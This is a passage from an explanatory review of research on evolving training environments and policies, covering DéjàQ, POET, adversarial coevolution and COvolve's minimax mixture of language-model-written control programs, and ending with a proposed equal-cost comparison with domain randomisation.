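DéjàQ beat domain randomisation on every test, but its gain over the original model on unfamiliar problems was within the margin of error. Domain randomisation made the model worse, perhaps because the templates were too basic for a model that had already been carefully trained. Selecting by learnability wasn't enough either, so the newly written problems must have mattered. None of these versions removed the archive's categories, so the results don't show how much diversity contributed.

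DéjàQ also used more computation. The processors that run the model to write, score and answer problems were busy 52% of the time, compared with 3% for domain randomisation. When all changes were allowed, 44% of the problems written by the original model were invalid, as were 37% of those written by the trained model. After training, a high learnability score no longer helped to filter out invalid problems.

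### Evolving both sides

Environments and policies can also evolve together. POET, an earlier algorithm, paired two-legged walkers with obstacle courses and moved walkers between courses when that helped. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that alternates between the two sides of a contest, building an archive for one side against fixed opponents from the other. In a wrestling simulation and a card game, this produced better solutions but lower coverage than evolving one side alone.

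COvolve, which Sygkounas and colleagues developed, gives both jobs to a language model, GPT-5.2. The model writes a control program for the current environment, then a harder environment to defeat the programs so far, and repeats. COvolve keeps all the programs and chooses one at random for each episode, with probabilities p_i that maximise the success rate in the worst stored environment:

max over p of [ min over j of Σ_i p_i m_ij ],

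where m_ij is the success rate of program i in environment j. Suppose program A succeeds 100% of the time in a maze and 20% in a locked room, while B succeeds 40% and 80% of the time. Choosing A one-third of the time and B two-thirds gives 60% in both environments, which is better than either program's worst result. But the choice is blind. An agent that could try both programs first would get 100% and 80%.

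The mixture kept its performance on earlier environments, while the latest program alone lost some of its own. The mixture's advantage was smaller in new environments. Both succeeded every time on three standard maze tasks, though these were simpler than the evolved ones. In a driving simulator, on a town absent from training, the mixture succeeded in 71% of episodes and the latest program in 62%, with only two runs of each. Choosing among all the programs with equal probability succeeded in 13%, so keeping old programs can hurt performance if the agent doesn't choose well among them.

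### No comparison at equal cost

None of these studies compares a behavioural archive with domain randomisation or rapid motor adaptation at equal training cost. DéjàQ has a domain randomisation baseline, but its archive holds problems instead of policies, and it used more computation than the baseline. Batra and colleagues compared one policy with archives, but they didn't vary the robot or the physics. Gaya and colleagues report that training a line of policies took about as many steps as training a single policy, but all their methods trained in one environment. Turrisi and colleagues varied the damage for both of their systems.

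A direct comparison could add varied environments to the fair test described earlier. Researchers would train four systems for the same number of steps: one policy in one environment, many policies in one environment, one adaptive policy in many environments, and many policies in many environments. They would test all four on shifts inside and outside the range covered by the varied training environments. If the benefit of an archive is that nobody has to foresee the change, its advantage over the adaptive policy should appear mainly outside that range.
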